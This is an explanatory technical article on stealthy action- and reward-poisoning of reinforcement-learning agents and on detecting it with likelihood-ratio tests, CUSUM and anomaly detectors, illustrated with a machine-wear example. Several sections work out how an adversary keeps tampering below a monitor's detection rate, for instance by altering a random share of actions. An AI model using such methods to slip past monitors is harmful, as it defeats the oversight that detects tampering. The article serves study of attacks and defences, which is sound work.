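# Stealthy poisoning of Markov decision processes through the control channel, and its detection

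## Agents, training signals and the points where they can be altered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Engineers apply the method to games, robots, recommender systems, self-driving vehicles and the defence of computer networks. In all of these, the agent relies on signals that it often cannot check independently. An attacker who can alter its actions before they reach a motor, its rewards before it receives them, or the stored records from which it learns can lower its performance or train it to behave as the attacker chooses. If the changes resemble ordinary noise, the owner may run the agent for a long time without noticing them.

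How much harm an adversary can do before being detected depends on the task, the adversary's access and what the owner records. In most of the theory, the problem is modeled as a Markov decision process.

### A machine that wears out

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

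As an example, a machine has two states, good and worn, and its operator has two actions, fast and careful. In the good state, an hour of fast running earns 8 and leaves the machine worn with probability 0.5. An hour of careful running earns 6 and leaves it worn with probability 0.1. A worn machine earns nothing while mechanics work on it, and after each hour it is good again with probability 0.5, whichever action the operator selects.

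A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always careful" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin every hour". Policies are commonly scored by average reward or discounted reward. The average reward is the long-run reward per step. Under "always careful" the machine spends five hours in six in the good state and earns 5 an hour on average, while under "always fast" it spends half its time there and earns 4. The discounted reward gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value V(s) of a policy is its expected total discounted reward starting from state s. With γ = 0.9, "always careful" has a value of about 51.6 from the good state and 42.2 from the worn one.

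Many learning algorithms estimate a related quantity, the action value Q(s, a). It is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action a once in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value V of the next state)

For fast running in the good state this gives 8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 51.6 + 0.5 × 42.2), or about 50.2. For careful running it gives 51.6. Fast running earns 2 more immediately but about 3.4 less in discounted future reward, so careful running is better by only 1.4. An agent that chooses by comparing its estimates of Q would switch to fast running if something raised its estimate for fast running by slightly more than 1.4 relative to its estimate for careful running.

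### One step of the loop

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits a time step into four exchanges between agent and environment (state, observation, action and reward) and allows an adversary to interfere at each. With storage and learning added, one hour of the machine's operation proceeds as follows.

1. A sensor reports the state, "good", to the agent. An adversary could falsify the report, or change the state itself by damaging the machine.
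2. The policy selects an action, "careful". This is the prescribed action.
3. The command travels along the control channel to the hardware, which carries out the executed action. An adversary in the channel could turn "careful" into "fast".
4. The machine moves to its next state, with the probabilities that belong to the executed action. An adversary with access to the environment could alter the probabilities themselves, for example by fitting a part that wears sooner.
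5. The reward arrives. In some systems the environment sends it and in others the agent computes it, as *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) notes, so either a message or a calculation may be the weak point.
6. The agent stores the state, the prescribed action, the reward and the next state. Anyone with access to the store could edit an entry.
7. The learning algorithm updates its estimates. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* treats faults in this step as a separate target, since they corrupt the learned values directly.

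Other papers divide the loop differently. A survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists five attack targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) places one adversary between the environment and the agent that can alter both the reward and the reported next state.

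### Fixed policies and learning agents

The first five steps take place whether or not the agent is still learning, but the last two matter only if it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which separates the training stage, when an adversary poisons the data by inserting or modifying training samples, from the deployment stage, when the adversary interferes with a finished model.

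Suppose the machine's agent has finished training and always prescribes careful running. An adversary who turns every command into "fast" cuts the average reward from 5 to 4. The policy does not change, and the average returns to 5 once the interference stops and the machine has settled. Russo and Proutiere (2021) study this case in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. Their adversary sees the state and replaces the action, and the agent cannot see the replacement. They call this "poisoning", although nothing in their model learns; in NIST's terms it is a deployment-stage attack.

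The control channel may be the exposed part of an otherwise well-protected system. *ASGARD* (2026) considers a drone whose policy and monitor are stored in read-only memory, where the adversary cannot alter them. The commands for pitch, roll and thrust change at every control step, so they must be stored in writable memory, where an adversary can overwrite them before the actuators respond. Small biases in these commands can make the drone drift gradually off course. The threat model excludes false GPS signals and attacks on the ground station.

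A fixed policy is easy to plan against, because the best attack on it is the solution of an MDP in which the victim is part of the environment, as McMahan and colleagues show. It is harder to find a policy that holds up against the best attack on it. This problem is intractable in general if the adversary can falsify observations, but McMahan and colleagues give efficient methods for many cases in which the adversary cannot.

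An agent that is still learning is hard to poison because its policy keeps changing. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, point out that the data the agent will learn from next do not exist yet, because they depend on its future policy. An adversary who lures the agent away from a high-reward action may also accidentally steer it towards a part of the environment with even higher rewards. But if the poisoning succeeds, its effects last after the adversary loses access.

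The control channel belongs to both kinds of attack because in step 6 the agent records the outcome under the action it chose, even if a different action was carried out. Suppose the adversary changes "careful" to "fast" while the agent is still learning. The machine earns 8 and perhaps wears out, and the agent records both results under "careful". *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) bases its model on this mistake, which the agent makes because it does not know that anyone can change its actions before they reach the environment. If the adversary makes the substitution every time, the records show the same earnings and wear for both actions, and the agent has no reason left to prefer careful running. It remains indifferent after the adversary has gone, until new experience corrects this, or permanently if training ends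 first.

Sun and colleagues show that editing the action in the stored record affects the learner in the same way as changing the executed action, provided the policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Either way, the record pairs one action with the results of another. They consider the edit easier to detect because the agent has access to the action it chose. Changing the executed action also wears out the machine during training, which editing the record afterwards does not do.

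The mismatch misleads the learner. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) showed that a simpler method, forcing an agent to take a certain action more often during training, changes how much the agent explores but not the value of the action.

Action poisoning is also limited because the adversary can only choose among outcomes that the environment already offers, whereas an adversary who controls rewards can set them to any value. In the example, "always fast" is the worst policy available. As long as the adversary leaves "fast" commands alone, it can make the two actions look equally good but cannot make fast running look better. Liu and Lai exclude the worst policies as targets for this reason.

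### What threat models vary

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an adversary can see, what it can change and what it wants. Published threat models differ enough that a result from one may not hold under another.

The adversary usually sees the state and the prescribed action, so the models differ more in what the victim observes. In Russo and Proutiere's main model, the victim computes the reward from the state and its own prescribed action. In *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (Santi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on the executed action, but the controller learns only the average reward, at the end, and must judge from the sequence of states whether it is under attack. Liu and Lai's learner receives every reward, each based on the executed action. When the adversary changes "careful" to "fast", the first victim therefore records a reward of 6,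 the second sees no figure until the end, and the third receives 8. The victim's prior knowledge also matters, because an operator who does not know how often the machine should wear out will not notice that it wears out too often. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* assumes that the agent does not know the transition probabilities, and treats this as the adversary's opportunity to stay hidden.

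Papers limit the adversary's changes per step, in total, or both. McMahan and colleagues define a set of permitted manipulations for each point in the loop, and this set may depend on what has already happened in that step. Sun and colleagues cap both the amount of change within one round of training and the number of rounds the adversary may alter. Rathbun and colleagues cap the share of training steps it may alter. Theoretical papers more often leave the total unlimited and measure it as an attack cost, which they define in different ways. Liu and Lai count the steps on which the executed action differs from the prescribed one. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, add up the absolute differences between true and altered rewards. A cost of 1,000 therefore means a thousand changed actions in Liu and Lai's measure, but could mean a million tiny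 reward changes in the other.

Because of this, theoretical work mostly examines how the total change an attacker makes grows with the length of training. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average change per step shrinks towards zero and the attack counts as efficient. Such results usually assume a no-regret learner, one whose average loss against the best policy shrinks to zero as training goes on. This assumption helps the adversary. Once a good learner has learned to treat the target policy as the best one, it seldom deviates from it, so an adversary who needs to act only when it does has little left to do.

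Researchers use "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently to describe what an adversary knows. NIST defines a white-box adversary as one that knows the machine-learning system fully and a black-box adversary as one that knows little or nothing about it, with grey-box cases in between. In reinforcement learning, an adversary's knowledge of the learner is separate from its knowledge of the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use a white-box adversary to analyse a known environment. Liu and Lai's black-box adversary starts with no knowledge of the learner or the environment. Sun and colleagues call an adversary white-box if it knows the learner's algorithm and policy, even though it has no prior knowledge of the environment. Keeping the environment secret is weak protection, because an adversary can learn about it by watching. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*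 (2026) lists five papers, dated 2021 to 2025, whose adversaries do this.

An adversary may want either to cause general damage, meaning to leave the victim with as little reward as possible, or to make the victim adopt a target policy. Sun and colleagues argue that general damage is usually harder for an adversary who starts out ignorant of the environment, because the adversary must first learn what the worst behaviour is and then lead the victim to it.

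### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Some authors call an attack stealthy if each change is small, an idea that comes from image recognition, where people miss slight alterations to a picture. Russo and Proutiere object that limiting the size of changes guarantees nothing about detection, because it ignores how the process unfolds over time. Rare changes can also become detectable over time. If an adversary speeds up one careful hour in ten, the chance of wear per hour rises from 0.10 to 0.14. Over a hundred hours in the good state, that means about 14 breakdowns instead of 10, which could be chance. Over ten thousand hours, it means about 1,400 instead of 1,000, and chance typically accounts for a difference of only about 30.

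In a second, statistical sense, an attack is undetectable if what the monitor records follows the same probabilities as it would without the attack, or nearly the same. The gap is commonly measured by KL divergence, which is roughly how easily data from two sources can be told apart. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) shows that large individual changes can pass this test if the false observations follow the pattern that true ones would have had. The same holds for actions. If the machine had a third setting that caused exactly the same wear as careful running but spoiled the product, an adversary could use it all day and the sequence of states would look normal. A controller that saw each reward would detect the attack at once, so whether an attack is undetectable depends on the monitor.

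Work on backdoors, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present, uses a third standard, which is that the poisoned agent should do about as well on its ordinary task as a clean one. An agent can meet this standard even when its training records show clear signs of tampering. Rathbun and colleagues found that earlier backdoor attacks had inserted rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5 into an Atari game whose rewards run from 0 to 1. A rule that flags any reward outside the natural range detects these attacks with no false alarms. A statistically stealthy attack can also fail the performance standard. The covert actuator that Santi and colleagues describe, for example, is designed to lower the average reward.

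## How a monitor detects a change in a controlled process

The time a monitor needs to detect an attack depends on how far the attack shifts the probabilities of the monitor's observations. Statisticians have worked out the fastest detection that any monitor can achieve.

### False alarms, misses and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a controller's action normally succeeds with probability 0.9, independently each time, and tampering would lower this to 0.7. A monitor that watches the successes and failures can raise an alarm when there is no tampering (a false alarm) or fail to raise one when there is (a miss). With a given amount of data, reducing false alarms increases misses.

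The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability under tampering divided by its probability in normal operation. For a failure this is 0.3/0.1 = 3, and for a success 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Ratios of independent trials multiply, so a monitor can sum their logarithms, adding 1.10 for each failure and subtracting 0.25 for each success. The Neyman–Pearson theorem, on which Franzmeyer and colleagues base their account of detectability, shows that comparing this total with a threshold gives the fewest misses of any test on the same data with the same rate of false alarms.

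The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when the data come from the tampered process. With f₁ for the tampered distribution and f₀ for the normal one:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σ f₁(x) × ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

In the example, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.154 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if tampering can produce an outcome that never occurs in normal operation, because one such outcome proves tampering. The divergence is also asymmetric, so the log-likelihood ratio averages −0.116 on clean data, not −0.154. The running total therefore tends to fall during normal operation and rise during an attack.

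KL divergence limits how well any test can detect a change. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a bound from information theory, which implies that a test with 5% rates of both false alarms and missed changes needs at least 23 trials to tell a success rate of 0.9 from one of 0.7, and at least 244 to tell 0.9 from 0.85. If the divergence of the whole record is zero, any test is as likely to raise an alarm without an attack as with one. To detect the attack, the monitor must then change what it observes, for instance by adding secret randomness (a watermark) to its own actions.

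### An unknown starting time

In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the test as optimal because, for given error rates, it needs the fewest observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. But the test assumes that tampering is present from the first observation or not at all, and an adversary can wait before attacking. After 1,000 clean trials the plain total in the example would be near −116, and an attack starting then would need about 760 trials to bring it back to zero.

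In quickest change detection, the observations follow one distribution up to an unknown change time and another afterwards, and the monitor must decide after each observation whether to raise the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes Lorden's version of the problem, which is to minimise the worst-case average detection delay while keeping the average time to a false alarm at T or more. The worst case is taken over all change times and everything the monitor might have observed before the change. This is reasonable when an adversary chooses the change time, though it is pessimistic for accidental machine failures.

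The standard solution is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It works as follows.

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. After each observation, add its log-likelihood ratio.
3. If the total is now below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total has reached the threshold, raise the alarm.

In the example, a failure raises the total from 0 to 1.10, and four or five successes bring it back down. With T = 10,000, a suitable threshold is ln(10,000), or about 9.21, so nine failures in a row would trigger the alarm, as would a longer stretch with too many failures. The reset in step 3 prevents a long period of normal behavior from hiding a later attack. The total equals the largest sum of evidence from any possible starting time to the present, but the monitor has to store only one number.

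Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The change is not visible in a plot of the data. A CUSUM test with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, the test would have detected it sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

### How long detection takes

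Lorden proved that, for large T, no monitor can push the worst-case average delay below about

ln(T)/I

where I is the information rate, the average evidence of tampering per step in KL divergence. For independent trials, I is simply D(f₁‖f₀). CUSUM attains this bound, and it is easy to see roughly why: the threshold is ln(T), and during an attack the total climbs by I per step on average.

If the success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, I is about 0.154, and for T = 10,000 the delay is about 60 trials. If it falls only to 0.85, I is about 0.0122 and the delay is about 750 trials. The second shift is a quarter as large but takes over twelve times as long to detect, because for small shifts the evidence per trial shrinks roughly with the square of the shift. This favours a patient adversary, since the smaller shift causes about 38 extra failures before the alarm and the larger one about 12.

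Reducing false alarms, by contrast, adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of T. Raising T a hundredfold, to a million, lengthens the first delay from 60 trials to 90.

These figures are approximations that get more accurate as false alarms become rarer. For a related test, the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) lists a simulated delay of 6.9 steps against a calculated 10.3 when false alarms were common, and 27.6 against 30.2 when they were very rare.

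A controlled process does not produce independent trials, since each state depends on the last. The statistician Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to such data, as *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) recounts. The monitor now uses the probability of each observation given the earlier ones, and under some conditions the same bound holds and a generalised CUSUM attains it. Russo and Proutiere apply this to the control channel. Their monitor compares how probable the next state is with and without the attack, given the current state and the prescribed action. The victim's own policy cancels out of the ratio. The information rate is then

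I = average of D(P^φ(s, a)‖P(s, a))

where P(s, a) is the normal distribution of the next state, P^φ(s, a) is the distribution under the attack φ, and the average runs over the states and prescribed actions that occur during the attack.

In the example of the machine that wears out, suppose the operator always prescribes careful running. If the adversary changes every "careful" to "fast", the chance of wear per good hour rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and each good hour yields 0.51 nats of evidence. Hours under repair yield none, because the adversary cannot affect the chance of recovery. Half the hours are good, so I is about 0.26, and at T = 10,000 hours the delay is about 36 hours. If the adversary speeds up only one careful hour in ten, at random, I drops to about 0.006 and the delay grows to about 1,470 hours, or two months of continuous running.

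### An unknown attack

CUSUM as described requires the monitor to specify the tampered distribution in advance, and a wrong guess can delay detection. If the monitor assumes a tampered success rate of 0.7 but the adversary lowers it only to 0.85, the total still tends to fall, by about 0.05 per trial, so the alarm goes off only after an unusual run of failures.

The generalized likelihood ratio test does not require the monitor to guess the success rate after the change. For every possible starting time of the change, the monitor finds the success rate that best fits the trials since then and computes the log-likelihood ratio of that rate against the normal rate of 0.9. It raises the alarm when the largest of these ratios crosses the threshold. For n trials with an observed success rate p, the log-likelihood ratio is n × D(p‖0.9). Eighty successes in 100 trials give about 4.4, and 160 in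 200 give about 8.9.

According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Lorden showed that a monitor can attain the bound for every changed distribution in a broad family without knowing which one applies. For finite T, however, the monitor has to keep more of the record and do more computation. It also needs a higher threshold, because trying so many explanations produces higher values by chance alone.

Lorden's formula also assumes that the changed distribution stays the same as T grows. However, an adversary who knows how cautious the monitor is can choose a smaller change to match. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies this case, where the changed distribution moves closer to the normal one as T increases.

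### Monitors without an exact model

All these tests require knowing the normal probabilities. An engineer may know them for a small machine, but nobody can write them down for a robot with dozens of joints or an agent that acts on camera images. Monitors for such agents learn normal behavior from clean recordings and give each new observation an anomaly score. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection.

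Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented an early detector for deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. They described each state by the values in the network's second-to-last layer and grouped the states by the action the agent chose. For each new state, they computed the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal states vary little. They tested the method on Atari games with noisy images, adversarially altered images and images from other games. When the recordings meant to be clean contained some bad states, a version that fits each group to its most tightly clustered points did as well as the original or better.

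This detector judges one state at a time, so it can miss an adversary who swaps actions, because each state that follows may look ordinary even though the transitions between states are wrong. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, therefore built benchmarks in which the dynamics change, and monitored the errors of a network that predicts what comes next. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues found that leading detectors missed disturbances that were correlated over time, and proposed DEXTER, which extracts features from stretches of observations. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, matched or beat contemporary detectors with only two summary statistics and about 600 times less computation.

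*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) provides the most useful comparison for tampered actions. It tested eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. The researchers fitted the detectors on 30 clean episodes of up to 500 steps, then ran 20 episodes for each disturbance, always starting it a third of the way through the episode.

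Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a disturbed step gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared each disturbed step with the same step of a clean episode, because some scores rise towards the end of an episode even when nothing is wrong. This comparison lowered the AUROC of one detector, based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, from 0.901 to 0.539.

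For each disturbance, the table shows Mittag and colleagues' results for the detector with the highest AUROC. The third column gives the share of clean steps that would trigger an alarm at a threshold that catches 95% of disturbed steps. The delays use each detector's own preset threshold, and a delay of 334 steps means the alarm never sounded.

| Disturbance | Best AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay (steps) |
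|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| All movement scaled up | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Stuck actuator | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movement scaled up only when the main engine is commanded | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The last row covers a change in action-conditioned dynamics, where one command no longer has its usual effect but everything else works normally. Even the best detector, PEDM, did little better than guessing. PEDM is a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and the commanded action.

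The stuck actuator is the disturbance closest to an attack on the control channel, since the hardware repeats an old action while the log records only what the policy commanded. The detector that scored 0.919 on this fault measured only how unusual the states were. Mittag and colleagues caution that it detected the consequences of the fault, a spacecraft in odd positions, and not the mismatch between commanded and executed actions. An adversary who kept the spacecraft in ordinary positions would be hard for such a detector to detect. None of the nine disturbances comes from an adversary trying to hide, so the scores probably overstate how well these detectors would do against one.

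The benchmark also covered only one environment, LunarLander, and one trained policy. In November 2026 the same researchers widened the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten policies in each. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a detector that compares how likely each step is forwards and backwards in time. Its average AUROC was 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM, on the four disturbances they could grade in every environment. The backward half proved unnecessary, since a version that used only the likelihood of the next state, given the state and the command, did about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. Averaging the score over 20 steps helped more because, like CUSUM, it combines evidence from many steps. At medium severity, averaging raised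 the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four steps.

Changes in action-conditioned dynamics remained hard to study, and they met the researchers' conditions for a fair test in only two of the six environments. In Breakout, a simplified Atari game, the best detector scored about 0.90, but in Acrobot, a swinging two-part pendulum, no detector scored above 0.65.

The November detectors were much faster than those in the table. PEDM took an average of 12.5 steps, compared with 272 in July across all nine disturbances. The disturbances, environments and thresholds all differed. In July PEDM raised an alarm only above the highest score it had given to a set of clean steps, whereas in November it flagged about 5% of clean steps. At that rate, a 500-step landing with nothing wrong would contain about 25 flagged steps. An operator who wanted 10,000 steps between false alarms would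 have to set the threshold far higher and wait longer for a real alarm.

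## Tampering with actions: damage against detectability

The delay formula ln(T)/I gives how long an attack with information rate I can go unnoticed, but not how much damage an adversary can do at that rate. Control engineers studied the trade-off between damage and detectability several years before anyone studied it in Markov decision processes.

### Earlier results from control theory

Much of the early work assumed that the owner runs one particular monitor. *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2016) considers an adversary who wants to steer a system, such as a remotely controlled helicopter, to a state the adversary chooses. The owner uses a chi-squared detector, which compares each sensor reading with its predicted value and raises an alarm if the squared gap is too large. The adversary must keep the probability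 of an alarm below a set limit. If that limit is even slightly above the normal false-alarm rate, staying below it protects the adversary only against this detector, and a test that also compared successive prediction errors might find the attack sooner.

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) allows the controller to run any detection test. The process is linear with Gaussian noise, and the controller predicts each sensor reading with a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements. The adversary replaces the control signal. An attack is roughly "ε-stealthy" if it gives the controller at most ε nats of evidence per step, measured by the KL divergence between attacked and normal readings. *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation* credits this group with introducing KL divergence as a measure of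 stealth.

Bai and colleagues measured damage as the extra error in the controller's predictions, in units where each sensor's normal prediction error has a variance of 1. With N sensor outputs, they proved that

extra error ≤ N × (δ − 1), where δ is the larger solution of δ = 1 + 2ε/N + ln δ

For one output, an attack at 1 nat per step can add up to 3.5 to the error, and an attack at 0.01 nats can add up to 0.21. For small ε the limit is close to 2√ε, so making an attack a hundred times less detectable reduces the maximum damage by only a factor of about ten. At ε = 0 the extra error is zero. If the inputs can produce any pattern of outputs, an adversary can reach the limit knowing only the command it is replacing, so seeing the state as well would not help it do more damage.

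The same paper splits the evidence into prediction errors that are individually too large or otherwise oddly distributed, and errors that are correlated over time. A monitor that checks one reading at a time can use only the first kind. A related technical note, *Stealthy actuator signal attacks in stochastic control systems*, also studies tampered actuator signals in linear systems, but defines stealth by limits on how fast the best test's false-alarm and detection probabilities can improve.

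### An attack on a fixed policy

Russo and Proutiere extended this approach to Markov decision processes in 2021 and presented the work at the 2022 American Control Conference. Their adversary replaces the actions of a victim whose policy is fixed, possibly at random, and the victim never sees the replacements. The victim computes its reward from the state and the action it prescribed, as is common in control engineering.

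Because of that last assumption, rewards give the monitor no evidence beyond what it already has. Suppose the operator of the machine that wears out always prescribes careful running, and an adversary always substitutes fast running. The machine is then in the good state half the time. The operator records a reward of 6 for each good hour, so the recorded average falls from 5 to 3, while true earnings fall only to 4 because fast running brings in 8 per good hour. The operator can see the fall in the recorded average, but it comes entirely from breakdowns, which the monitor has already counted.

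If the environment supplies the reward and bases it on the executed action, a monitor can also use the rewards to detect the attack. With fixed rewards, an 8 where 6 was due would expose the first substitution. Russo and Proutiere therefore require random rewards in this version of the problem, and they add a second term to the information rate, the KL divergence between attacked and normal rewards. If hourly earnings were normally distributed around 6 or 8 with a standard deviation of 4, each good hour would yield another 0.125 nats. With one false alarm per 10,000 hours, the detection delay would drop from 36 hours to 29. Adding the two terms understates the evidence when the adversary substitutes only some actions, because high earnings and breakdowns would then tend to occur together, and a monitor could look for that too.

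### Does a robust policy exist?

Russo and Proutiere proved a limit on the discounted value that any such attack can take from the victim:

lost value ≤ [2γR/(1 − γ)²] × d

Here R is the largest possible reward, and d is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two actions give to any set of next states. A substituted action harms the victim only by changing the next state. The values of two states differ by at most R/(1 − γ), which limits the harm from one substitution. The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the adversary can substitute actions at every later step too. If all actions had the same effect on the next state, d would be zero and the adversary could do no harm.

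The upper bound on the loss does not include the victim's policy, although similar bounds for attacks on observations do. Russo and Proutiere take this as a hint that the loss depends mostly on the process, that a robust policy may not always exist, and that detection may therefore be the better defence. Their cautious wording is warranted, because the loss itself could still depend heavily on the policy.

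For the machine, with γ = 0.9, R = 8 and d = 0.4, the bound is 576, yet no policy can have a value above 80. If the operator prescribes "always careful", the worst attack lowers the value of starting in the good state by 18.6. If the operator prescribes "always fast", no attack does any damage, since the only possible substitution makes breakdowns rarer. The bound is the same for both policies. In general, it improves on the obvious limit of R/(1 − γ) only if d is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). This threshold is about 0.056 here and 0.005 for γ = 0.99, and actions differ by more than that in most useful control problems.

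A better argument for the same conclusion is that an adversary who can replace any action with any other at every step has full control over how the states evolve, so the policy affects only what the victim records. Such an adversary can hold the machine's true earnings to 4 an hour whatever the operator prescribes. Changing the policy is therefore no defence against an unrestrained adversary.

An adversary that fears detection holds back, however, which can make robust policies worth looking for again. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues, 2025) models a continuous-time game between an adversary and a controller. The adversary adds a disturbance to the control input and is penalized for each nat of evidence it leaves, while the controller picks the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. The game has a solution in which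 neither side gains by changing its policy, but only under fairly restrictive assumptions. The cost must be quadratic in the control input, with less weight on control in the directions where the noise is strong. The paper tests the method on simulated unicycle navigation and cruise control. The resulting policy is robust in the sense that no other policy does better against its worst attack, though the loss may still be large.

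### Size limits do not ensure stealth

In Russo and Proutiere's model, the victim sees the next state but cannot compare the executed action with the prescribed one, so keeping the two close does not necessarily help an adversary hide. A small change to an action can have a conspicuous effect on the next state, while a large change can have none. The victim may also use a test unrelated to the adversary's measure of distance.

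Russo and Proutiere's main experiment, a warehouse that restocks every day, includes both a small change that reveals tampering and a large one that leaves no evidence. The warehouse holds up to 35 items and sells an average of 6 a day. Suppose it has 10 in stock and the policy orders nothing, but the adversary orders one item. About one day in 400, no customer comes and the stock rises to 11, which is impossible without an order. One such day proves tampering, so the information rate is infinite for a change of one item. Now suppose the stock is 30 and the policy orders 5, which fills the warehouse. If the adversary orders 30 instead, the model discards the 25 extra items, and tomorrow's stock has the same distribution as before, so the change leaves no evidence and does no damage. Russo and Proutiere had to restrict the actions available to their size-limited attack, beyond the size limit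 itself, to keep its information rate finite.

The size of a falsification still matters when the defence is a robust policy. Franzmeyer and colleagues, who study falsified observations, point out that robust policies can withstand small falsifications, while an alarm that triggers a fallback plan can deal with conspicuous ones. The attacks that evade both defences are large but hard to detect statistically.

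### What the information rate measures

Russo and Proutiere's information rate is the average KL divergence between P^φ(s, a) and P(s, a), the distributions of the next state with and without the attack. P^φ(s, a) is a mixture of the next-state distributions for all the actions the adversary might execute, weighted by how often it executes each one. The comparison is with the prescribed action a, so fast running is suspicious if the operator ordered careful running but normal if the operator ordered fast running. The victim's policy therefore affects how visible the damage is, even though it may not prevent the damage.

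The average is taken over the states that occur under attack, which can help the adversary. An attack that drives the process into states where actions make little difference, such as when a machine is under repair, becomes harder to detect as it succeeds. Because the average is taken over the long run, a short burst of tampering at the start does not affect it, even if the tampering was obvious.

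Random tampering can be much harder to detect than deterministic tampering because of the mixture in P^φ. In the table, the operator always prescribes careful running, and the adversary randomly turns a fixed share of the good hours into fast ones. The rewards are those the victim records, which are normally 5 per hour, and the delays assume one false alarm per 10,000 hours.

| Good hours altered | Recorded reward per hour | Information rate (nats per hour) | Detection delay (hours) | Recorded reward lost before the alarm |
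|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.69 | 0.006 | 1,470 | 460 |
| 25% | 4.29 | 0.032 | 290 | 207 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 0.096 | 96 | 120 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.255 | 36 | 72 |

From the last row to the first, the hourly loss falls by a factor of about 6 and the information rate by a factor of about 40. The monitor can detect that breakdowns have become somewhat more common, but not which hours the adversary altered. If those hours were known, the information rate for the attack in the first row would be 0.040 nats per hour instead of 0.006. On this machine, an adversary who follows a fixed rule based on the state and the prescribed action must alter either every good hour or none.

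Patience pays here too, as the last column shows, but an adversary with little time would still prefer the bottom row.

Randomness does not always help the adversary. Patil and colleagues found that the best attack in their continuous-time model adds a deterministic bias to the natural disturbance, whereas the best attack in Bai and colleagues' discrete-time model is random. A monitor that records a noisy process continuously can measure the strength of the noise exactly, even over a short interval, so any added noise of the same kind reveals the attack with certainty.

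### A measure for defenders

A defender can also solve the reverse problem of finding the least detectable attack that causes a given loss. Russo and Proutiere fix the victim's policy and an average reward ρ, then minimize the information rate over attacks that keep the victim's average reward at or below ρ. Repeating this for several policies shows which one would make an attack causing that loss easiest to detect.

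With ρ = 4, the least detectable attack on "always careful" alters 37.5% of the good hours. Its information rate is 0.062, and the monitor needs about 150 hours to detect it. An operator who tosses a coin each hour to choose between careful and fast running normally earns about 4.4, and the least detectable attack that lowers this average to 4 would take about 350 hours to detect. This attack has to remove less reward because the coin-tossing policy normally earns closer to 4. If both operators instead want to notice a 20% loss, the delay is still 150 hours for "always careful" but only about 72 for the coin toss. Which policy makes tampering easier to detect therefore depends on whether the owner cares about a minimum level of reward or a drop from the usual level.

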